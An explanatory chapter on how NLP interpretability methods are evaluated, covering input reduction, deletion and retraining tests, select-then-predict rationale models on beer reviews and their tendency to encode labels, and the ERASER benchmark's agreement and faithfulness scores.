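The words this procedure keeps can be weak evidence for the label. The classifiers in these experiments could not answer "can't tell", so they had to choose a label even for an empty input, and a reduction succeeds as long as the original label still scores highest. In the invented review, the classifier gave "negative" a score of 0.52 on "We saw it on Friday" alone, which is practically a guess but would still count as a success.

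Input reduction also keeps deleting words until any further deletion would change the prediction. If a review contains six good reasons for its label, the method removes five of them and then starts deleting words from the sixth. It stops close to the point where the prediction changes, where a model's behavior is likely to be least sensible.

A word's importance can also change as other words are deleted. In another SQuAD question, about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after one other word was deleted. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks combine words. In a linear classifier like the 2007 SVM, deleting a word would not change the ranking of the others.

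A minimal sufficient set may be one of many sets of words that produce the same label, and which one remains depends on the order of deletion, so it is not a summary of the evidence.

### Does the model rely on nonsense?

These results have two possible explanations. The model may rely on fragments that mean nothing to people, even when it reads the full text. Or a question like "did" may be so unlike the training data that the model's confidence on it is poor evidence of how it handles normal questions.

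The best evidence that models can rely on features that make no sense to people comes from images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, deleted 95% of the pixels in small photographs from ten classes, keeping those that best preserved a trained classifier's confidence. One classifier's accuracy was 92.5% on both the full and the reduced test images. Four people shown 100 of the reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people shown the originals. Carter and colleagues then trained new classifiers only on reduced images, so that such images were no longer out of distribution. These classifiers also reached 92.5%, while new classifiers given a random 5% of the pixels reached only 50.3%.

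So the scraps contained patterns that predict the label on new images, and the classifiers' confidence was not just an accident of strange inputs. However, the original classifier's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may pass information about the label to the new classifier. Feng and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on text, but they found that a second SNLI model with a different design gave the same prediction on 81.3% of a sample of reduced inputs, so those predictions can't be a quirk of one network. SNLI is known to contain words that let a model guess the label without the first sentence.

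Evidence for the other explanation also comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform color. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same kind of classifier from scratch on the damaged photographs, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the first classifier failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on. Someone running a deletion test on that classifier alone would have attributed the whole drop to the missing pixels.

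Here strange inputs change the prediction, whereas in input reduction the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues attribute that stability to overconfidence. Training rewards high confidence in the right label on real examples but never low confidence on fragments, so the model's confidence can stay high on inputs that belong to no label. They got similar results from versions of the SQuAD model saved after each round of training, so longer training was not the cause.

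Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the objection needs to be stated more carefully. When a trained model loses confidence after a deletion, the deletion did cause the loss. A model used to fragments might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. They see a problem because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing each word with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The mask never appeared in this training, so the model's response to it depends largely on its starting state and on settings such as the random seed. Each importance score is calculated by subtracting this largely arbitrary response from the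 model's response to the word.

The objection is stronger when the deletions have done more damage to the text. "Where did practice Super?" is unlike any real question, so the model's answer to it is weak evidence of anything. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is missing only "Broncos". The model's answer doesn't change without that word, which is better evidence that the model never used it, and leave-one-out, which stops after one deletion, would have found this too. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a better test still, because the result is an ordinary question with a different correct answer.

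### Training models to expect missing words

Feng and colleagues tried to teach their models to be unsure about fragments. They ran input reduction on the training examples and continued training with two goals:

maximize Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct predictions on the normal examples x, and the second rewards uncertainty on the reduced examples x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when every label gets the same probability, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The table shows results before and after this extra training.

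| Task | Model accuracy | Average words left by input reduction | Human accuracy on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.7 → 51.6 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.7 → 32.4 (entailment pairs) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.6 → 51.9 |

After retraining, the question about Astor's money shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not have this effect, so it depended on the specific fragments that had misled the models. But people still scored only 51.6 on the reduced SQuAD questions, against 80.6 on the originals, and they hardly improved on the reduced entailment pairs. Retraining also changes the model, so the new rationales make more sense but don't show what the old model was using.

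Hooker and colleagues proposed a different reply, which is to retrain the model after removal. In their method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a researcher uses an importance method to rank the parts of every training and test input, deletes the top 10%, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy, then does the same for larger shares. If the importance method finds the important parts, accuracy should fall faster than it does after random deletions. On photographs, three popular gradient-based methods did no better than random deletion and often did worse, although they had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

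ROAR can make an accurate importance method look unfaithful when a text contains repeated evidence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model relies on "great", and an importance method correctly ranks that word highest. Masking "great" and then "movie" barely hurts a retrained model, because it can still infer the sentiment from the second sentence. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the importance scores after every round of retraining, so that "liked" rises to the top and is masked next. They tested four importance methods on eight datasets with two kinds of model. No method was consistently the best, and how faithful each one was depended on both the model and the task.

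Retraining does not directly test the model a developer is using, because it produces a new one. If accuracy falls, the deleted words carried information that a model could learn from, so the original model probably used them, though this is not certain. The same reservation applies when researchers train a new model on human highlights alone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores partly reflect the structure of the data, however good the importance method is. It advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone, but leaves the effect on text to future work.

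A third reply is to prepare the model for deletions during its original training, so that developers can test the same model they deploy. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The special training also made the results of deletion tests depend less on how words are deleted. Researchers can cut a word out, replace it with the mask token, replace its numerical values with zeros, block the network's attention to it, or average over likely substitutes. When the same words were deleted from short film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more with zeros than with the mask token. After the training, the choice of method made almost no difference.

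Models trained on text with missing words usually got worse scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness than ordinary models. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tried random subsets of words for each example and kept the best. The average sufficiency score was 0.15 for the models trained with missing words and −0.02 for ordinary models. The negative score means that the best fragments made ordinary models slightly more confident than the full text did, as input reduction would suggest. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models get misleadingly good scores because it is easy to find a strange fragment that pushes their confidence to an extreme. Comparing two models by deletion scores could therefore favor the one that handles fragments less sensibly.

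Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refined and tested this kind of training. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa on intact texts. With every token masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the specially trained models did at least as well as that guess. In a statistical test comparing the network's internal values on masked texts with those on validation texts, masked texts fell consistently within the normal range only for the specially trained models.

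With such a model, leave-one-out becomes one of the best importance methods. Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words step by step and measured how much further performance fell than with random masking, as the area between the two performance curves. On short film reviews the area was 51.6 for leave-one-out, 56.4 for a beam search over the order of masking and 12.2 for a plain gradient method. Some of leave-one-out's advantage arises because both the method and the test mask words. The method also needs models that learned to fill in masked words before they learned the task, so it doesn't transfer directly to models that write text from left to right, as most large language models do.

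Recent papers differ on how much a model must be prepared for inputs with deleted words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that a deletion counts as evidence only if training prepared the model for the kind of altered input it produces. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores. This reduced the bias from missing inputs in the paper's experiments, though the paper notes that the bias may be harder to remove in some kinds of model.

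### Better ways to search for the words

Even with a well-prepared model, it is hard to find the right words among so many combinations. Hase and colleagues compared several search methods, allowing each the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per text. One was LIME, a widely used method that deletes random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. Random search, which picks the best of many random subsets, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Only their own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random subsets, changes each a little at a time and keeps a change only if the score improves. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it gave ordinary models a comprehensiveness score of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for random search.

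*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* avoids choosing between separate subsets. Its method, MaRC, gives each word a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends the word with neutral filler:

blended word = λ × word + (1 − λ) × filler

Each word has a number λ, which is 1 when the word is intact and 0 when filler has fully replaced it. Because λ can take any value in between, the computer can adjust all the numbers together by following the gradient, as in training a network. It adjusts them to raise the model's score for the label on the blended text and lower it on the reverse blend, where filler replaces the important words. The method also favors keeping few words, and each word's number influences its neighbors', which leads to connected phrases.

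The researchers applied MaRC to a standard BERT classifier of film reviews trained without human highlights. The table compares it with occlusion, which hides parts of the text and measures the effect, and with Shapley sampling, which adds words in random order and records how much each one changes the prediction. Agreement with human highlights is a token F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Agreement with human highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
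|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the preference for phrases | 0.447 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agreed best with people, but Shapley sampling did much better on both deletion scores, which resemble its own procedure. When the researchers removed MaRC's preference for connected phrases, agreement with people fell and comprehensiveness rose slightly. Some of the resemblance to human rationales therefore comes from MaRC's search, which favors the kind of phrases people tend to mark, rather than from the model. The researchers caution that the rationales will make no sense to people if the network's reasoning is unlike human reasoning. The classifier was not specially prepared for missing words, so the objection about strange inputs applies to these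 scores too. MaRC is also slow and can take two to three minutes on one text.

Large language models have revived interest in input reduction because shorter prompts are cheaper to run. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) kept shortening prompts that contain worked examples as long as the content of the model's output stayed the same. On average, 65.3% of the characters could be removed, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) suggests that such shortened prompts may also show which information a model relies on most.

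That inference is risky for these models because they bring so much knowledge of their own. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that a large language model may still predict a sentiment from a text with every sentiment word removed, and may answer questions when the input lacks the necessary information. For instance, the model might recognize the film in a review and answer from what it already knows about it. The remaining words would then be a cue for evidence that was never in the text, so deleting words could not remove that evidence. This is a different problem from the model mistaking nonsense for evidence or receiving an input too strange to interpret.

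## Beer reviews: models that select their evidence before predicting

A problem with deletion tests is that they give damaged texts to a model trained on whole ones. Lei and colleagues, who used the "ruby red-amber color" beer review to define a rationale, avoided this problem by building a select-then-predict model. One component, the selector, reads the full review and marks some of its words. A second component, the predictor, receives only the marked words and uses them to predict the rating. Because the predictor is trained on fragments, they are not out-of-distribution inputs for it.

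The model learns only from reviews and their star ratings. Unlike the 2007 film-review classifier, it isn't trained on human rationales, so it can't match people's evidence by copying it.

### Training on ratings alone

The selector is a neural network that reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector marks word t and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a selection z, for a review x with rating y, is:

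cost(z, x, y) = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the predictor's squared error when it reads only the selected words, so a low value means the rationale is sufficient. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, which favors connected phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalty for selecting a phrase of five neighboring words in the middle of a review is 5 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0027. The penalty for five separate words is 5 × 0.0003 + 10 × 0.0006 = 0.0075. The separate words are the better choice only if they reduce the squared error by more than 0.0048. For comparison, a prediction that is wrong by half a star has a squared error of 0.01.

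Training a network normally means changing its internal numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the cost. That requires the cost to change smoothly, but a word is either in the rationale or out of it. Computing the average cost over all possible selections would solve this, but a review of 145 words, the average length, has more than 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few selections at random, using the selector's current probabilities, and ran the predictor on each. The training then made low-cost selections more probable relative to high-cost ones:

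update direction for the selector = average over the samples of cost(z) × gradient of log p(z | x)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the selector assigns to selection z, and training moves against this direction to reduce the loss. The predictor learns from the same samples at the same time. Newer models often replace the random trials with a smooth approximation of the all-or-nothing choice. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) does this but keeps the two components and the limit on length.

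### Did the words come from the right sentence?

The data came from BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give an overall score. These ratings have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating from praise of the taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues kept 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect, those whose rating was hardest to predict from the other four. They left out taste because it was still too strongly correlated with the overall score.

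People had labeled each sentence in 994 other reviews with the aspect it described. The table shows precision, the share of selected words that fell in a sentence about the right aspect. Every method selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM), highest-weighted words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
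| Attention network, words with the highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector, each word chosen independently | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector, each choice depending on earlier ones | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selector learned which sentences discuss appearance without being told which ones they were. But the test measures only the topic of the sentence. A selector that marked "the" in a sentence about a beer's color would get full credit, because the annotators never marked the words that justified the rating. Precision also doesn't measure how much evidence the selector missed. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds that each aspect often has a single sentence that gives a clear opinion on it, so a selector can do well by finding the right topic.

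Lei and colleagues also trained their model to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum. A selection of about 12% of the words scored 54.6 for ranking similar questions above others, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question and 60.0 for its title. The selected words were therefore a useful summary, but this doesn't show that a person would choose the same ones.

### When the selection becomes a code

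Training rewards the selector for any words that let the predictor get the rating right, even if those words aren't evidence. In a toy case from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. For the invented negative review "We saw it on Friday, and the plot drags and the acting is dreadful", the rationale would be "We". The predictor only has to learn whether its one word came from the start or the end. Its predictions are always right and the rationale is as short as possible, but the rationale explains nothing, a failure the paper calls degeneration.

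This is possible because the selector reads the whole text and can work out the label, then pass it on through the words it selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the labels contain no noise and there are at least as many words as labels, selecting one word is enough to encode the label. If the training objective penalizes longer selections, such a code is the optimal solution. A length penalty meant to make rationales readable can therefore lead the selector to choose words that are meaningless as evidence.

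To see whether this happens, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained the 2016 design on the parts of beer reviews that discuss appearance, labeled "positive" or "negative". Training penalized rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colors. Most of these texts begin with the beer's color, so the selector can learn to select some colors for positive reviews and others for negative ones. For a negative review that calls the beer "pretty gross" and compares it to swamp water, the model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no".

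"Cloudy" is real evidence, so this rationale is only partly meaningless. But the model was right on 76.4% of new reviews, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full texts, which suggests that the color code didn't generalize well. Lei and colleagues' precision test could not have detected the problem, because every word in these texts is about appearance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example, chosen for effect, in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*. A model of the 2016 design correctly classified a review as negative about a beer's aroma, but the only text it selected as its rationale was a dash.

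*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a definition that helps to separate codes from evidence. A selector leaks the label if knowing that this particular selector made the selection changes the probability of the label. For example, a dash in a beer review gives no information about the smell, but if a selector picks dashes only from negative reviews, a dash from that selector reveals the label. The word "dreadful" would suggest a negative review whether a selector, a person or a coin toss had picked it.

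### A third player for the leftover words

In the toy case, the words outside the rationale still contain all the real evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to prevent degeneration by adding a second predictor, which reads only the leftover words and learns to predict the label from them. The selector then incurs an extra penalty if this leftover predictor does too well:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − leftover predictor's loss + h, 0)

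Here h is the target gap between the two losses. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector picks "We" from the invented review. Both predictors can then do well, the first by using the code and the leftover predictor by reading "drags" and "dreadful". If both have a loss of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks "drags" and "dreadful" instead, the leftover predictor can only guess, so its loss is about 0.69 when the two labels are equally common, and the penalty falls to zero.

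The paper proves that a selection rule minimizes the selector's total loss if its rationales are sufficient, comprehensive and compact, because each condition minimizes one part of that loss. The proof assumes that both predictors are powerful enough to use all the information in the words they receive.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find this minimum, or that such a rule exists. If every sentence of a long review gives another reason for its label, no rationale can be both compact and comprehensive. The theorem is also about how much information the words carry, not whether a person would recognize them as reasons. A selector could pick "drags" and "dreadful" and add a comma as a code. Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly object that the third player can bring missing evidence into the rationale but can't keep noise out.

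Another selector in the experiments first predicts the label from the whole text, then uses that label to choose words. The table gives the results with and without the third player. The first two columns are for whole reviews, with rationales of 10% of the words. The last two are for the texts about appearance only, with rationales of about eight words.

| Model | Accuracy, whole reviews | Words in the right sentence | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
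|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design, third player | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label predicted first | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label predicted first, third player | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Predicting the label first made the model about as accurate as one that reads the whole review (87.6%), but its rationales got much worse. The leftover words then predicted the label almost as well as the selected ones, as would happen if the selected words were a code for the label. Adding the third player fixed most of this problem, but for the 2016 design it lowered the accuracy from leftover words by only 1.4 points. Even the lowest accuracy from leftover words, 73.2%, was far above the 51% reached when nothing was left over, so plenty of evidence stayed outside the rationales, perhaps because eight words are too few to hold it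 all.

The researchers also hid the rationale words and asked two people to guess the label from the rest. With the 2016 design, they guessed correctly 63.5% of the time and felt they lacked enough information in 43.5% of cases. With the third player and the label-first selector, these figures were 58.0% and 54.0%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so hiding the second model's rationales removed more of the evidence people could use.

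### Is the rationale faithful by construction?

The main argument for select-then-predict models is that their rationales must contain every word the predictor used, because it never receives the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues list this guarantee, known as "certification of exclusion", among the design's unique advantages. Importance scores have no such guarantee, because they estimate the influence of words that were all available to the model. On this view, the only open question is whether the rationale is plausible.

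Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, object that the guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which reads every word and can determine the prediction through its choice. In their fictional example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose that "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, which would not cite a country as a reason. The selector could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then mark "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to output "negative".

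The predictor used only "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would make the prediction positive, because the selector would pick different words. A deletion test can reveal this dependence on "Iran" if it removes the word before the selector reads the review, but a test of the predictor alone would miss it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the trouble comes from what people assume when they see highlighted words. People may assume that the model summarized the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then gathered evidence for its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call assigning such intentions to a model social attribution, and they count an explanation as aligned only if the model behaves as people would assume. A select-then-predict model isn't guaranteed to work in either way. Its selector may make a hidden first prediction that the visible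 prediction merely repeats, which would make it a predict-select-predict model.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such hidden predictions by training a new classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For the 2016 design, it guessed the model's decision correctly on 69.1% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%. For FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, it was right on 54.2%. They stress that the result doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. Positions may also be legitimately informative, for instance if reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end.

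Their alternative is to predict, select and then verify. The predictor reads the full text and decides. A selector then picks words, and the predictor must reach the same decision from those words alone. The rationale is only meant to support the decision, so a hidden first prediction is no longer a problem. Accuracy doesn't drop either, whereas the 2016 design made about 38% more errors on beer reviews than a similar model that read the full text.

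But this design can't guarantee that the unselected words had no influence on the prediction, because the predictor has read the whole text. It also brings back the problem of strange inputs, since the predictor must handle both whole texts and fragments. Jacovi and Goldberg address this by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts. As with the minimal sufficient sets of the previous section, several sets of words could pass the check.

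### Recent work on codes

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can form even when the data contain no shortcuts. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but an untrained selector happens to pick them slightly more often from positive ones. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Picking full stops from positive reviews then lowers the selector's loss, so the selector picks them more often and the association grows.

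Researchers trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while one trained on whole reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment, though some of the low score may be because the second predictor had trained only on whole reviews. The 95% accuracy also didn't carry over to new reviews, so part of it is memorization. The experiment shows how easily a predictor fits meaningless selections, but it is weaker evidence that a working code had formed between the selector and predictor.

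To fix this, they add another selector, called the attacker, which learns to pick words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick one from a negative review. The predictor is also trained to give both labels a probability of 50% on the attacker's selections. This weakens the association with the full stop, so choosing it no longer helps the original selector.

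Adding the attacker to the 2016 design improved agreement with human annotations in all nine beer-review experiments. When the model selected about 10% of the words as evidence about appearance, the F1 score for agreement rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. The researchers also added the attacker to a newer variant, in which the selector and the predictor share part of their network. On the same test, its F1 score was 57.7 with a small recurrent network but only 33.6 with BERT, a stronger language model.

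An adversary can also make it possible to guarantee that the selected features are informative about the label. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. A selector that shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands reveals the label through its choice, although neither feature is informative in itself. In the paper's design, a helpful selector and a deceptive one both send features to a classifier, which isn't told which selector sent them and may answer "Don't know!". The rates at which the helpful selector succeeds and the deceptive one fails on test data give a minimum for how much the selected features reveal about the label.

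Unlike the theorem about the third player, this result doesn't require the components to be optimal. Wäldchen and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the third player's setup can't easily produce such a bound. Their bound gets weaker when certain features are concentrated in a few examples of one class but spread over many examples of the other. They tested it only on small datasets.

The selector can also encode information in what it leaves out. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. The temperature always matters, because it determines which sales count. But if the selector omits it only on warm days, the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. It then predicts as well as before, with one fewer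 item in the rationale on those days.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training goal can favor such omissions. In tests on artificial data with a similar switch, where the researchers knew which features mattered, two older methods identified the switch as important in only about 51% and 58% of cases. Their method fills each gap with a random value drawn from the data, so that a missing value no longer stands out. It identified the switch in 100% of cases in the median run. The proof that nothing leaks requires the random values to fit with the selected ones, but in practice the researchers drew each value separately. They tested the method on images and tables of numbers. Text may be harder, because random words in the gaps of a review could change what the remaining words mean.

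### Are short rationales good for people?

Even without a code, prediction accuracy is a poor guide to whether the selector has found all the evidence. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half shows that the comment is positive, so adding the other barely improves the prediction, and training does little to make the selector include it. Liu and colleagues instead select words that produce large internal values in the predictor. In their experiments, this gave better rationales than training on accuracy.

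The penalty on length assumes that people understand short rationales better, but it makes rationales even less complete. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a select-then-predict model that can produce rationales of any chosen length. From each of 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly, they extracted rationales covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. They also prepared random selections of the same lengths for comparison. 110 crowd workers then guessed the sentiment of reviews from the visible words alone, and no worker saw the same review twice.

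When people saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. Longer rationales were more useful. At 40% of the text, F1 scores were 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. Beyond that length, people gained little.

The study used one dataset and one model, and it measured whether people could guess the label, not whether they understood why the model chose it. Still, most earlier models for these film reviews had selected only 10% to 30% of the text.

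## ERASER: scoring agreement with people and influence on the model separately

By 2019, researchers had tested rationale methods on film, beer and hotel reviews, forum questions and sentence pairs, and had scored them in almost as many ways, so it was hard to say which method was better. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to make the results comparable. It puts seven datasets with human rationales into one format and scores rationales separately for agreement with people and for influence on the model's prediction, rather than ranking methods by a single score.

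The table shows the average length of a text in tokens, the share of it that people marked in the training data, and how well people agreed on what to mark.

| Dataset | Task | Tokens | Marked | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome, according to a clinical trial report? | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
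| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

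The evidence in a trial report is about 60 of nearly 5,000 tokens, while in a sentence pair it is about four of 16. People marked whole sentences in most of the longer texts, but they marked phrases in the film reviews, which come from the 2007 project.

The original annotators often stopped once they had marked enough evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the texts. The share of text marked rose from 7–9% to 19% in film reviews, and from 1.4% to 4.5% in trial reports, where medical professionals spent 31 minutes on each document. Under the original marks, a method loses points for finding real evidence that the annotator skipped.

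The agreement column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 10 tokens in a text of 100, with 8 tokens in common. They agree on 96 tokens, the 8 that both marked and the 88 that neither did. But two people marking 10% of the tokens at random would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78.

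DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement among annotators substantial or better on every dataset they measured, but some of the values are weakly supported. The 0.85 for FEVER comes from only 24 documents. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote, which makes agreement look higher.

### Scoring agreement

When a method returns a definite set of words, ERASER compares it with the human rationale token by token and phrase by phrase. Suppose a person reads the invented review "We saw it on Friday, and the plot drags and the acting is dreadful" and marks "the plot drags" and "the acting is dreadful", seven words in all, while a method returns "plot drags" and "dreadful".

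Token F1 combines precision, the share of the method's words that the person marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the method found:

precision = 3/3 = 1.00

recall = 3/7 = 0.43

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.60

The phrase measure divides the number of words two phrases share by the number of words in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Plot drags" shares two of three words with "the plot drags", so it scores 0.67 and matches. "Dreadful" shares one of four words with "the acting is dreadful", so it scores 0.25 and doesn't match. One of the method's two phrases matches, so precision is 0.50. One of the person's two phrases has a match, so recall is also 0.50, as is F1.

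Token F1 and phrase F1 can differ sharply. On film reviews, the 2016 select-then-predict design, trained without human rationales, scored 0.322 on token F1 but 0.012 on phrase F1. It picked many of the words that people had marked but almost never a marked phrase. Training on human rationales lowered token F1 to 0.285 and raised phrase F1 to 0.124.

Importance scores rank every token but don't separate evidence from the rest, so ERASER tries every possible cutoff. Suppose the person marked only "drags" and "dreadful", and a method ranks "drags" first, "Friday" second and "dreadful" third. No cutoff selects exactly the two marked words, because "Friday" ranks between them.

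| Words kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| drags | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| drags, Friday | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| drags, Friday, dreadful | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). In a simple version of the calculation, precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range and 0.67 over the second, so the area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. If "Friday" had come first, the area would be 0.58.

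These scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline as a floor and human performance as a ceiling. In a long text, a random ranking gets an AUPRC close to the share of tokens that people marked, so it scores 0.014 on trial reports. People's average token F1 against the reference marks was 0.871 on FEVER and 0.617 on BoolQ. A pair of BERT models, one trained to find the marked sentences and the other to predict from them, reached 0.812 on FEVER, close to the human score, but only 0.134 on BoolQ.

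For models that select words before predicting, DeYoung and colleagues reported only agreement with people, because they considered such models faithful by construction. The codes and hidden predictions found in the beer-review models weaken that assumption.

### From importance scores to deletion scores

To run a deletion test on importance scores, a researcher has to decide how many tokens to delete. ERASER's simplest method uses the average length of the human rationales in that dataset, about 72 tokens for a film review. The model may rely on a different number of tokens than people do. If a classifier relies on only three, the test also removes about 70 that it doesn't use.

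ERASER therefore also deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averages the lost confidence:

average comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σ [confidence on the full text − confidence without the top k%]

The divisor is 6 because the sum also counts the starting point, where nothing is missing and the loss is zero. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on a 200-word review, and the deletions have these effects:

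| Share deleted | Words deleted | Confidence left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

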